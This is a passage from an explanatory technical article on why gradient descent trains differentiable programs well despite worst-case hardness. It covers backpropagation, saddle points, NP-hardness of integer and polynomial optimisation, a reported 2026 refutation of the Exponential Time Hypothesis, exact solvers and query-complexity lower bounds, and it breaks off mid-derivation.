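# Why gradient descent works on differentiable programs despite worst-case hardness

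## Gradients, local minima and the puzzle

Gradient descent is a method for minimising a function by repeatedly changing its inputs a little in the direction that lowers the function fastest. It is the standard way to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. The function to minimise is the loss, which takes a setting of the parameters and returns one number measuring how badly the program performs on a set of training examples. For most networks, the loss has a complicated shape. Computer scientists have long known that minimising such functions is intractable in general, yet gradient descent usually succeeds on neural networks.

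The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, is the list of its partial derivatives, one per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter alone moves. Taken together the entries point in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent steps the opposite way:

w_new = w − η ∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the parameters, and η, the step size or learning rate, is a small positive number that the person running the training chooses.

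The loss is usually an average over training examples, so with a million examples, an exact gradient requires computing a million gradients at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses the average gradient of a random batch of, say, a thousand examples. This estimate is noisy but correct on average, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) explains, and the computation it takes depends on the size of the batch, not the dataset. Practitioners nearly always train large networks with SGD or a descendant such as Adam, which also adjusts the step size separately for each parameter.

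None of this requires a neural network. A differentiable program is any program whose output has a derivative with respect to its adjustable parameters at almost every setting. Flux's *What Is Differentiable Programming?*, an essay on the website of a machine-learning software library, gives physics simulators and ray tracers as examples. A much smaller one will do here. A car travelling at 20 metres per second stopped in 44 metres, and someone wants to estimate the driver's reaction time t (in seconds) and a braking constant k. The car covers 20t metres before the driver brakes and 400k metres afterwards, so the program is:

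```
d = 20*t + 400*k
e = d - 44
L = e*e
```

The first line predicts the stopping distance, the second computes the error, and the third squares it to give the loss. With a first guess of t = 1 and k = 0.05, the prediction is 40 metres, the error is −4 and the loss is 16.

### What a gradient costs

To get the gradient, start at the last line and work upwards. The loss changes at a rate of 2e, here −8, per unit of e. Since e moves one for one with d, the rate per unit of d is also −8. One unit of t adds 20 to d, so the derivative with respect to t is −8 × 20 = −160. One unit of k adds 400, so the derivative with respect to k is −3,200. Both numbers came from the same backward pass, and the −8 had to be worked out only once. If the first line had contained a thousand parameters, each would have cost one more multiplication. (Where a value feeds several later lines, its derivative is the sum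 of what comes back from each of them.)

A step with η = 0.000001 now moves t to 1.00016 and k to 0.0532, and the loss drops from 16 to about 7.4. A step ten times as long overshoots, and the loss rises to 78.

This procedure is reverse-mode automatic differentiation, called backpropagation when applied to neural networks. The obvious alternative, finite differences, runs the program once, then once more for each parameter with that parameter changed slightly, which takes n + 1 runs for n parameters. Suppose a network has a billion parameters and one evaluation of its loss takes a tenth of a second. Finite differences would need 1,000,000,001 evaluations, or a little over three years, for a single step, while reverse mode would need well under a second.

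The amount of computation in the backward pass, measured in evaluations of the original function, does not grow with the number of parameters. This is usually called the cheap gradient principle, as in *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024). Estimates of the number of evaluations vary somewhat. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) gives a guaranteed maximum of six and a typical figure of two or three, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says it is often four to five. For polynomials, Baur and Strassen proved that computing the whole gradient takes at most five times as many arithmetic operations as computing the function. Baydin and colleagues also timed reverse mode and finite differences on a formula from fluid physics. Reverse mode took 1.5 times as long as the function itself with one variable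 and 2.0 times as long with fifty, while finite differences took 1.1 times as long with one variable and 29 times as long with fifty.

The drawback of reverse mode is its memory use. The backward pass needs the intermediate values of the forward pass, so the computer must either store them or recompute them. For a chain of 1,024 operations, storing everything takes 1,024 memory slots. Blondel and Roulet describe a scheme that keeps only ten values at a time but requires about five times as many forward operations.

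So computing a gradient takes relatively little work even for a billion parameters, which makes gradient descent practical at this scale but doesn't determine whether the steps lead to a good solution.

### Minima, saddle points and curvature

Where gradient descent ends up depends on the shape of the loss. The easy case is a convex function, such as x², for which the straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph. A stationary point is a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops there. On a convex function, every stationary point is a global minimum, meaning that no other setting has a lower value. The braking program has a convex loss, but it has many global minima because one measurement cannot determine two parameters. Every pair of t and k with 20t + 400k = 44 gives a loss of zero.

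Non-convex functions lack this guarantee. For example, f(x) = 3x⁴ + 4x³ − 12x² has slope 12x(x + 2)(x − 1), so its stationary points are −2, 0 and 1. The global minimum is at −2, where the value is −32, and 0 is a local maximum. The point 1 is a local minimum because its value, −5, is lower than at any nearby point, and it is called spurious because that value is higher than the global minimum. Gradient descent with small steps converges to 1 from any positive starting point, and the gradient there is zero, which gives no information about the lower minimum at −2.

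With two or more parameters, a loss can also have stationary points called saddle points. The smallest possible "deep" network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If it is trained to return 1 when the input is 1, its squared loss is (ab − 1)². This loss is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but it is 1 halfway between them, at a = b = 0, so it is not convex. The midpoint is a saddle point because the gradient there is zero, and the loss falls if both weights move in the same direction but rises if they move in opposite directions.

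The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, describes this curvature. For (ab − 1)² at the origin, it has zeros on the diagonal and −2 in both off-diagonal entries. Its eigenvalues, the curvatures along its eigenvectors, are 2 and −2. At a stationary point, all-positive eigenvalues mean a local minimum, and mixed signs mean a saddle. If one eigenvalue is zero and the rest are positive, the Hessian alone does not determine which it is. The braking loss has one zero eigenvalue everywhere, because raising t by 0.2 and lowering k by 0.01 does not change the predicted distance.

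The toy network's loss is also an example of a non-convex function with no spurious local minima. Its only stationary points are the saddle at the origin and the curve ab = 1, where the loss is zero.

### Integer programs and worst cases

The standard examples of hard optimisation look quite different. In an integer linear program (ILP), the goal is to maximise or minimise a linear function under linear constraints, using only whole-number variables. For example, suppose a bag holds up to 10 kilograms, and we can choose from one item that weighs 6 kilograms and is worth 10, and two items that each weigh 5 kilograms and are worth 7. If xᵢ is 1 when we take item i and 0 when we leave it, the problem is to maximise 10x₁ + 7x₂ + 7x₃ subject to 6x₁ + 5x₂ + 5x₃ ≤ 10.

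If fractions were allowed, the best plan would be to take all of the first item and four fifths of the second, for a value of 15.6. Replacing a discrete problem with a continuous one like this is called relaxation. But rounding the fraction down leaves only the first item, worth 10, while the best legal packing omits that item and takes the other two, which are together worth 14. There are only eight packings to check with three items, but about 10¹⁵ with fifty.

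Integer programming is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The claim is about every case because NP-hardness belongs to worst-case analysis, which judges an algorithm by its worst performance on any input of a given size.

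The worst-case standard can mislead, and Roughgarden (2020) gives well-known examples in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*. The simplex method, an algorithm from the 1940s for linear programs whose variables need not be whole numbers, routinely handles millions of variables. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed linear programs on which it takes exponential time. The first algorithm with a polynomial guarantee for all linear programs was uncompetitive in practice. Almost every natural way of stating clustering as an optimisation problem is NP-hard, yet simple methods regularly find sensible clusters in real data.

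### The puzzle, and three claims inside it

Neural network training is Roughgarden's most striking example. Computer scientists used to consider minimising such non-convex losses intractable, yet gradient descent and its variants regularly reach a local minimum, and sometimes a global one, quickly. Chatterjee (2026) describes the same contrast in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*. For a general non-convex function, even certifying that a point is a local minimum can be NP-hard, yet gradient descent often finds global minima of the training loss.

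The puzzle concerns only the training loss. Whether a trained network also generalises to examples it has never seen is a separate question, which Roughgarden calls the statistical mystery, as opposed to the computational one. In principle, gradient descent could succeed completely, reaching a loss of zero, with a network that had memorised its training set and was useless on anything new.

Gradient descent's success would be easy to explain if real losses, though not convex everywhere, behaved like convex functions along the path that training takes. *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky, 2024) tests this by adding up, over a training run, how steeply the loss sloped down towards the point where an earlier run had ended, and comparing that with the total for how much loss remained to be removed. On a convex function the ratio of the first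 total to the second is at least 1, but the standard convex arguments still work, with a weaker guarantee, if it is comfortably above 0. The ratio stayed above 0.5 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and above 0.1 for the language model BERT. For GPT-2, another language model, it was negative, so on balance the downhill direction pointed away from where the earlier run had ended. Training on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, showed a similar lack of convexity. Near-convexity may therefore explain some training runs, but not the ones most like modern practice.

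Part of the difficulty is that "gradient descent works" can mean at least three things: training reaches a local minimum, a global minimum, or a low loss. These are easy to confuse, but one can hold without another even in one dimension. In the quartic above, x = 1 is a local minimum, but its value of −5 is poor. The value at x = −1.9 is −31.7, which is almost the best available, although the slope there is 6.6 and so the point is not a minimum.

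A flat loss curve is poor evidence that training has settled into a local minimum, though textbooks and casual discussion often assume that it has. If it had, the weights would stay close to that point. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, tracked the weights of networks whose loss had apparently converged and found them still moving long distances through flat regions.

Whether training reaches a global minimum depends on which function is being minimised. Golikov (2019), in *An essay on optimization mystery of deep learning*, trained a small image network on 4,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and found that SGD reached a global minimum of the training error, the share of training pictures that the network gets wrong. But error changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so SGD instead reduced the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer.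 Golikov points out that this loss has no global minimum at any finite setting of the weights. For example, if a model has one parameter w and gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), the loss is log(1 + e⁻ʷ). This is 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10, and it keeps falling as w increases, with no stationary point. Training this model to w = 10 would therefore give a very small loss without reaching a local or global minimum.

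If a model has enough parameters to fit the data exactly, its squared loss can reach zero, and the claim that gradient descent finds a global minimum can be literally true. For a large language model, nobody knows the lowest possible training loss, so nobody can say how close a given run came to it.

The remaining claim is that gradient descent reaches low loss, which is what practitioners measure and need. This claim is the weakest in one respect, because it requires nothing of the gradient or the rest of the loss landscape. It is still puzzling, because Roughgarden notes that for many NP-hard problems, even finding an approximately optimal solution is NP-hard.

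## Why integer programs are hard and why smoothness alone does not help

The usual proof that integer programming is NP-hard starts from a logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", as in "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. A computer can translate any problem into 3-SAT in polynomial time if it can check proposed solutions to that problem in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore prove that P = NP, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*.

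### From clauses to inequalities

To turn a formula into an integer linear program, write 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of x₂ is then 1 − x₂, and the clause above holds exactly when at least one of its three parts equals 1:

x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ ≥ 1

Each clause gives one such inequality, so a formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses becomes an ILP with 1,000 variables, each restricted to 0 or 1, and 4,000 constraints. The whole-number solutions are exactly the formula's satisfying assignments. Any fast algorithm for ILPs would therefore also solve 3-SAT fast, so ILP is at least as hard as 3-SAT. Translating ILPs into 3-SAT would only show that ILP is no harder than 3-SAT. The translation needs no objective function and no large coefficients, so even finding one whole-number point that meets all the constraints is NP-hard.

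Relaxing this ILP, by letting each variable take any value from 0 to 1, makes it trivial to solve. If every variable is ½, each clause adds up to 1½, which is more than the 1 it needs, so the relaxation has a solution even when the formula is unsatisfiable. For example, the eight possible clauses on three variables, one for each pattern of negations, can't all be satisfied, because every true/false assignment violates exactly one of them. Setting every variable to ½ still solves the relaxation. Rounding that solution doesn't help, since ½ is equally close to 0 and 1.

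Other relaxations are more informative. In the vertex cover problem, the goal is to choose the fewest points in a network such that every link has at least one chosen end. If the network has 100 points and a link between every pair, the relaxed solution gives each point a value of ½, for a total of 50. The true answer is 99, because leaving out two points would leave the link between them uncovered. The relaxed answer is too low by nearly a factor of two here, and for any network the factor is at most two. Rounding values of ½ or more up to 1 and the rest down to 0 gives a valid cover at most twice the size of the best one.

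Gradient descent needs a slope, and a discrete objective doesn't have one because its inputs cannot change by a small amount. Rounding the inputs first would extend the objective to fractions, but the resulting function would be flat between sudden jumps, so its gradient would be zero wherever it existed. The relaxation has a gradient, but its objective is linear, so the gradient is the same at every point. In the previous section's packing problem, with items worth 10, 7 and 7, the gradient is always (10, 7, 7).

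A search could instead compare each packing with those that differ from it by one item. If it starts with only the 6-kilogram item in the bag, worth 10, it stops there, because removing that item reduces the value to 0 and adding either of the others breaks the 10-kilogram limit. The best packing, worth 14, is three changes away.

### Easy discrete problems and hard smooth ones

Whole-number variables do not always make a problem hard. Satisfiability can be solved in polynomial time if every clause has two parts instead of three. Assigning 50 workers to 50 jobs at the lowest total cost is an integer program with about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible assignments. Its relaxation always has an optimal solution in whole numbers, so a linear-programming algorithm can solve it.

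Nor does smoothness make a problem easy. In the number-partition problem, the input is a list of positive whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ, and the question is whether they can be split into two groups with the same total. Let xᵢ be 1 if the i-th number goes into the first group and −1 if it goes into the second. The difference between the two totals is then the sum of the aᵢxᵢ. Now let each xᵢ be any real number, and minimise

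f(x) = (Σ aᵢxᵢ)² + Σ (xᵢ² − 1)²

Both parts are sums of squares, so f is never negative. The second part is zero only if every xᵢ is 1 or −1, and the first is zero only if the groups balance. So f reaches zero exactly when a partition exists. Number partition is NP-complete, so deciding whether such a polynomial reaches zero is NP-hard. The global minimum is therefore hard to find in general, even though f has derivatives of every order at every point and its gradient takes only a few operations per variable to compute. Sums of squares can encode much more than partitions. *Optimization over Nonnegative and Convex Polynomials With and Without Semidefinite Programming* (2018) shows how to turn any system of polynomial inequalities whose solutions lie in a bounded region into a single sum of squares that is zero somewhere other than the origin exactly when the system has a solution.

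For a = (3, 3, 2, 2, 2), the two 3s balance the three 2s, so f is zero at (1, 1, −1, −1, −1). Suppose that gradient descent starts instead at (1, −1, 1, −1, 1), where the groups total 7 and 5 and f = 4. With small steps, it converges to approximately

(0.768, −1.131, 0.871, −1.092, 0.871)

where f is about 0.444. Writing s for the weighted sum Σ aᵢxᵢ, which is about 0.21 here, each entry of the gradient is 2aᵢs + 4xᵢ(xᵢ² − 1). At this point the two terms cancel in all five entries. The pull towards balance is exactly as strong as the pull back towards 1 or −1.

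This point is a local minimum rather than a saddle point because all the eigenvalues of its Hessian are positive. The Hessian is the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix with entries 2aᵢaⱼ and a diagonal matrix with entries 12xᵢ² − 4, which here are about 3.07, 11.35, 5.10, 10.31 and 5.10. Its eigenvalues are therefore all at least about 3.07. Exchanging equal numbers or reversing all the signs produces eleven more copies of this spurious local minimum. The only global minima are the balanced split and its mirror image.

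This example is tiny, and number partition is hard only when the numbers have many digits. If they are small, a computer can solve the problem by keeping a table of every total that some group could reach. But other smooth problems are hard even with small numbers, a property called strong NP-hardness. *Treewidth and the complexity of box-constrained quadratic programs* (2026) proves that minimising a polynomial of degree four, with every variable between 0 and 1, is strongly NP-hard even if the variables form a chain in which each interacts only with its neighbours.

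The chain problem can be much easier when its variables are discrete. If each variable could take only ten values, a computer could work along the chain from one end, recording the lowest cost so far for each value of the current variable. That takes about a hundred comparisons per link. In the continuous problem, a variable can take arbitrarily many values between 0 and 1, and the hardness proof uses them to carry products of whole numbers along the chain.

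Lowering the degree does not get rid of the hardness. Under linear constraints, a quadratic function with no negative eigenvalues is convex, and minimising it is tractable. With a single negative eigenvalue, finding the global minimum is already NP-hard, as Ahmadi and Zhang (2020) note in *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic*. The trick of forcing variables to ±1 with the equation xᵢ² = 1 is also quite general. *Complexity aspects of local minima and related notions* (2020) uses it to encode a problem about dividing networks into a cubic polynomial, and so proves that deciding whether a cubic has any stationary point at all is strongly NP-hard. (Neural network training has hardness results of its own, which the next section covers.)

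### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

If P ≠ NP, then NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms, but it doesn't determine how much longer than polynomial time an algorithm must take. Both 2^√n and 2ⁿ grow faster than any polynomial, but for n = 10,000 the first is 2¹⁰⁰ and the second is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Trying every assignment of a 3-SAT formula with n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Cook mentions a branching algorithm from 1985 that takes only about 1.618ⁿ steps, which is still exponential but reduces 10³⁰ steps to about 8 × 10²⁰ for 100 variables.

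In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a limit to this kind of improvement. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. A stronger version, SETH, is that the best possible running time for k-SAT, where clauses can have up to k literals, gets arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ as k grows. Neither has been proved, but researchers have used them as assumptions in hundreds of other results.

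Both are false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently published algorithms that beat 2^(cn) for every positive c once n is large enough, each with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. Apart from a polynomial factor, the new running time is

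2^(C n log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant for each clause length. Compared with brute force, the exponent n is divided by √(log n) / (C log log n). This divisor grows without limit, which is what refutes ETH, but it grows extraordinarily slowly. With C = 1 and natural logarithms, it is about 1.4 for a million variables and 2.8 for 10¹⁰⁰ variables.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's algorithms in plain language. Counting satisfying assignments is easy if a formula splits into separate parts, because a computer can count each part and multiply, but hard formulas don't split. The algorithm therefore alters the formula by an amount T, where T = 0 gives the original formula and certain other values give formulas that nearly split. The count becomes a polynomial in T, which the algorithm reconstructs from the counts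 at those other values and then evaluates at T = 0.

In the paper's small example, the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃" share x₂. Replacing x₂ in the second clause with (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃ makes the count 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the clauses no longer share a variable, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope is −2, so extrapolating back to T = 0 gives 3 + 2 = 5, the correct number of satisfying assignments. For large formulas, most of the computation goes into finding the slopes and the effects of the remaining links.

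None of this makes any real formula easier to solve. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that the algorithm in the main text only does exhaustive search until the input has 2^(10¹⁰) variables. A second algorithm, in an appendix, has the faster running time given above, but it is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81.

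Anthropic's algorithm is no more practical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) compares its proven bound with the best earlier algorithms on formulas with as many clauses as variables. The bound was better only above about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses. Improvements to the construction lowered this threshold to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still a 127-digit number. Simpler proofs have followed, including an 18-page one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, but they do not necessarily give faster algorithms.

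### What the refutation changes

The refutation matters mostly for theory, because many lower bounds on other problems assumed ETH or SETH. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives several examples. ETH implied that finding k mutually connected points in a network of n points takes time that grows roughly like n to a power proportional to k. SETH implied that no algorithm can find a perpendicular pair among n vectors of moderately high dimension much faster than comparing every pair. These bounds may still be true, but ETH and SETH no longer support them.

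Some others are now false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) shows that subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT carry over to vertex cover and the related independent set problem. Cluster editing asks whether at most k changes to a network's links can turn it into separate, fully connected groups. Under ETH, no algorithm could solve it in time subexponential in k, but *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives one by showing how to transfer running times from 3-SAT.

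The new algorithm does not help with many NP-hard problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. If a problem of size n becomes a formula with n log n variables, the running time is still worse than 2ⁿ, because the algorithm divides the exponent by less than log n. Fortnow gives two examples. The best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through n places, still take roughly 2ⁿ steps in the worst case. Subset sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, still takes roughly 2^(n/2). Subset sum is an integer program with a single constraint, so the refutation does not provide a subexponential algorithm for ILPs in general.

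A hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990 can replace ETH and preserve most of the old bounds in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this because n log log n / √(log n) eventually exceeds n raised to any fixed power below 1. For 3-SAT formulas that can be drawn in the plane without crossings, ETH ruled out any running time of 2^(o(√n)), where the exponent becomes negligible compared with √n. The Stearns and Hunt hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49.

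The clause-by-clause translation above proves that ILP is NP-hard without relying on any of these hypotheses, and the proof holds whatever the running time of 3-SAT turns out to be. P versus NP remains open. ETH would have implied that P ≠ NP, but its failure does not imply that P = NP, because the new running time is still far more than polynomial.

### How exact solvers manage anyway

People can still solve some large integer programs. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the programs that engineers and planners write usually have structure that an algorithm can use. Modern solvers combine several methods to rule out enormous numbers of candidates without checking each one.

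Branch and bound divides a problem into cases and uses the relaxation to decide which cases to search. In the packing problem, the relaxation has a value of 15.6, so no packing can be worth more. The solver then splits on the 10-point item. If that item is left out, the relaxation's solution includes both other items whole, which is a legal packing worth 14. If it is included, the bound is still 15.6, so the solver must search further, but neither of the other items fits in the remaining 4 kilograms and the value is only 10. Both cases are now settled, so 14 is optimal. If the second bound had been 13.9, below the 14 already found, the solver could have discarded that case without searching it, and on a large problem one such comparison can eliminate billions of candidates.

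Cutting planes tighten the relaxation instead. The first two items together weigh 11 kilograms, which is over the limit, so every legal packing satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The same applies to the first and third items, so x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1. These inequalities keep every whole-number solution but exclude the fractional plan worth 15.6. With both added, the second and third items can each contribute at most 7(1 − x₁), so the total is at most 14 − 4x₁. The relaxation's optimum is now 14, at a whole-number point, so no branching is needed. Most ILP solvers combine cuts with branching, a method called branch and cut.

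SAT solvers rely mainly on clause learning. The solver assigns trial values to some variables and follows the consequences until it either satisfies the formula or reaches a contradiction. Suppose it has assigned thirty values, including x = true and y = true, and the formula contains the clauses "not x or not y or z" and "not x or not y or not z". The first forces z to be true and the second forces it to be false. The solver traces this contradiction back to x and y alone, out of the thirty values, and adds a new clause, "not x or not y". That clause rules out the quarter of all possible assignments in which x and y are both true, so the solver never has to try that combination again elsewhere in the search.

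These methods work at sizes that worst-case analysis would suggest are hopeless. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues used Concorde, a branch-and-cut program for the travelling salesman problem, to find the shortest tour of 85,900 locations on a computer chip and prove that no shorter one exists. Written as an integer program with one yes-or-no variable for each pair of locations, that problem has about 3.7 billion variables, although Concorde handles only a small share of them at a time. The calculation took about 136 years of processor time across many machines. With n as the number of locations, a worst-case bound of 2ⁿ steps is a number with 25,859 digits. SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with more than a million variables from hardware and software verification.

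A formula's size is a poor guide to its difficulty, though. Random 3-SAT formulas with fewer than a thousand variables can be too hard for the same solvers if they have about 4.26 clauses per variable, near the point where such formulas stop being satisfiable. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,825 with two colours contains a single-coloured solution to a² + b² = c². The SAT formula for this problem needs at most 7,825 variables, one for each number, but solving it took 800 processors about two days and produced a 200-terabyte proof.

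Exact solvers, unlike gradient descent, also provide evidence about all the solutions they did not visit. Even a solver that stops early can report how far from optimal its answer might be. For example, if it has found a packing worth 14 and an upper bound of 15.6, the best packing is worth at most 15, since all the values are whole numbers. Gradient descent on the partition function stops at 0.444 with a gradient of zero and positive curvature in every direction, and nothing it has computed distinguishes that point from a global minimum.

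## What local search can guarantee in the worst case

No one can guarantee that gradient descent will do much better on an arbitrary smooth function than it did on the partition function. What can be guaranteed depends on whether the method has to find a global minimum, a local minimum, or just a point where the gradient is small.

Many of the results treat the function as a black box. The method picks a point, receives the value and gradient there, and uses all the results so far to pick the next point. Its efficiency is measured by the number of points it queries. Bounds on this number don't rely on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP, but they apply only to methods that learn about the function through queries. NP-hardness concerns functions written out as formulas, which an algorithm may inspect in full.

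### Finding a global minimum

Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin developed this way of counting queries and proved that the number needed for global minimisation grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization* (Nesterov, 2012) gives a short proof of one such bound. It concerns functions of n variables, each between 0 and 1, whose value changes by at most Lδ when every variable changes by at most δ. Dividing each side of this cube into p equal parts gives pⁿ cells. If a method makes fewer than pⁿ queries and every answer is 0, at least one cell contains no query. The function could still have a dip of depth L/(2p) in the middle of that cell and be 0 everywhere else, so the method can miss the minimum even though every answer was correct.

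With L = 2 and p = 100, the dip is 0.01 deep. In ten variables there are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ cells, so no method can guarantee accuracy better than 0.01 with fewer than 10²⁰ queries. Making that many queries would take about 3,200 years at a billion per second.

Gradients don't reveal the dip, because the function is flat everywhere else. Smoothness helps somewhat by making the dip shallower, but if L instead limits how fast the gradient changes, a dip of radius r can still be Lr²/4 deep. With L = 2, cutting each side into three leaves room in each cell for a dip about 0.014 deep. There are 59,049 cells in ten variables and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ in a hundred. In a million variables, the number of cells has 477,122 digits.

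Smoothness alone doesn't exclude functions that are flat except for one hole. Few people would expect a training loss to look like that, but any better guarantee has to use some further property of the loss to rule out such functions.

### Finding a small gradient

The exponential disappears if the method only has to find a point where the gradient is small. Suppose that the gradient is L-Lipschitz, which means that the gradients at two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. Let g be the gradient at w and ‖g‖ its length, and consider moving from w to w − ηg. At the start of this step, the loss falls at a rate of ‖g‖² per unit of step size. By the time the step size has reached t, the point has moved a distance t‖g‖, so the gradient has changed by at most Lt‖g‖ and the loss is still falling at a rate of at least ‖g‖² − Lt‖g‖². Adding up these rates from t = 0 to t = η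 gives

f(w − ηg) ≤ f(w) − η‖g‖² + (L/2)η²‖g‖²

This inequality is called the descent lemma. The right-hand side is smallest when η = 1/L, and a step of that size lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2L).

So as long as the gradient is longer than some target ε, every step removes more than ε²/(2L) from the loss. Let Δ be the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Since the total decrease can't exceed Δ, gradient descent must reach a point with a gradient of length ε or less within

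2LΔ/ε²

steps. With L = 10, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.01, this is 400,000 steps, whether the function has ten variables or ten billion.

The number of variables can still matter through L and Δ, and L may not be finite. The two-weight network's loss, (ab − 1)², has a curvature of 2b² in the direction of a, so no finite L works for the whole plane. The lemma also guarantees a decrease only if η is below 2/L, and real training often violates that condition, as a later section shows. A small gradient also doesn't imply a low loss. If gradient descent starts at the saddle point of (ab − 1)², the gradient is already zero, so it meets its target without taking a step, but the loss is 1.

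If nothing else is known about the function, no method improves on 1/ε² by more than a constant factor. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* that every algorithm, even one that makes random choices and receives all the higher derivatives at each point, needs at least a constant times LΔ/ε² queries on some function. Each hard function depends on a long list of hidden directions. The gradient's norm stays above ε until the algorithm has moved far enough along all of them, and each query reveals at most one new direction.

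The construction needs 2T + 1 variables to force every deterministic algorithm to make T queries. In low dimensions, other methods can do better than gradient descent. Carmon and colleagues cite a grid search by Stephen Vavasis that needs only about 1/ε queries for functions of two variables. Ignoring constants, that is 100 queries at ε = 0.01, compared with 10,000 for gradient descent.

Stronger assumptions about the function also reduce the count. The table gives rates, without constants and logarithms, from *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) and its companion paper.

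| Assumption | Method | Steps needed | At ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz gradient | Gradient descent | 1/ε² | 10⁸ |
| Lipschitz gradient and Hessian | Accelerated gradient method | 1/ε^(7/4) | 10⁷ |
| Lipschitz Hessian | Newton's method with cubic regularisation | 1/ε^(3/2) | 10⁶ |
| Lipschitz gradient, convex function | Accelerated gradient method | 1/ε | 10⁴ |

All four rates are optimal or close to it. The exponent in the second row is 1.75, and the best known lower bound for deterministic methods that use only gradients has an exponent of 12/7, or about 1.71. The Newton method takes fewer steps but needs the Hessian at each one, and the Hessian of a network with a million parameters has 10¹² entries.

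In high dimensions, parallel hardware doesn't improve the worst-case rate either. *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of successive rounds still grows as 1/ε², even if a method can make any polynomial number of queries at once in each round, as a cluster of processors could. The hard functions in the proof depend on a hidden random grouping of the variables, and even a huge batch of queries almost certainly uncovers only one more group per round. The proof needs roughly 1/ε⁴ variables, or 10⁸ at ε = 0.01, which is fewer than the number of parameters in many language models. In a fixed low dimension, parallel queries do help, since a single round can cover a fine grid.

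Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) needs more gradients because its gradients are noisy. For noise with variance σ², Zhou and colleagues give a lower bound that grows as 1/ε² + σ²/ε⁴, and SGD matches it. At ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, the noise term is 10⁸ and the 1/ε² term is 10⁴.

### Checking and finding a local minimum

The Hessian determines whether a stationary point is a local minimum unless its smallest eigenvalue is zero, in which case the question can be very hard to answer. Murty and Kabadi (1987), in *Some NP-Complete Problems in Quadratic and Nonlinear Programming*, proved that checking whether a given point is a local minimum is NP-hard, even for a polynomial of degree four with no constraints.

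A function of two variables shows where the trouble comes from:

h(u) = u₁⁴ + u₂⁴ − c u₁²u₂²

The gradient and Hessian of h at the origin are zero for every value of c. The origin is a local minimum if c = 1.9 but not if c = 2.1. When c = 2.1, h rises along both axes but falls along the diagonal between them, where h(0.1, 0.1) = −0.00001.

With more variables, the downhill direction may be a combination of any subset of them, and there are 2ⁿ subsets. Murty and Kabadi's own proof starts from the subset-sum problem, but a version that Ahmadi and Zhang use is easier to follow. Take a network of n points and let h(u) be the sum of dᵢⱼuᵢ²uⱼ² over all pairs i and j, including i = j. The coefficient dᵢⱼ is k − 1 if i = j or if the two points have a link, and −1 otherwise. Now choose s points with no links between them, set their variables to t and set the rest to zero. The s diagonal terms contribute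 s(k − 1)t⁴ and the s(s − 1) others contribute −t⁴ each, so

h = s(k − s)t⁴

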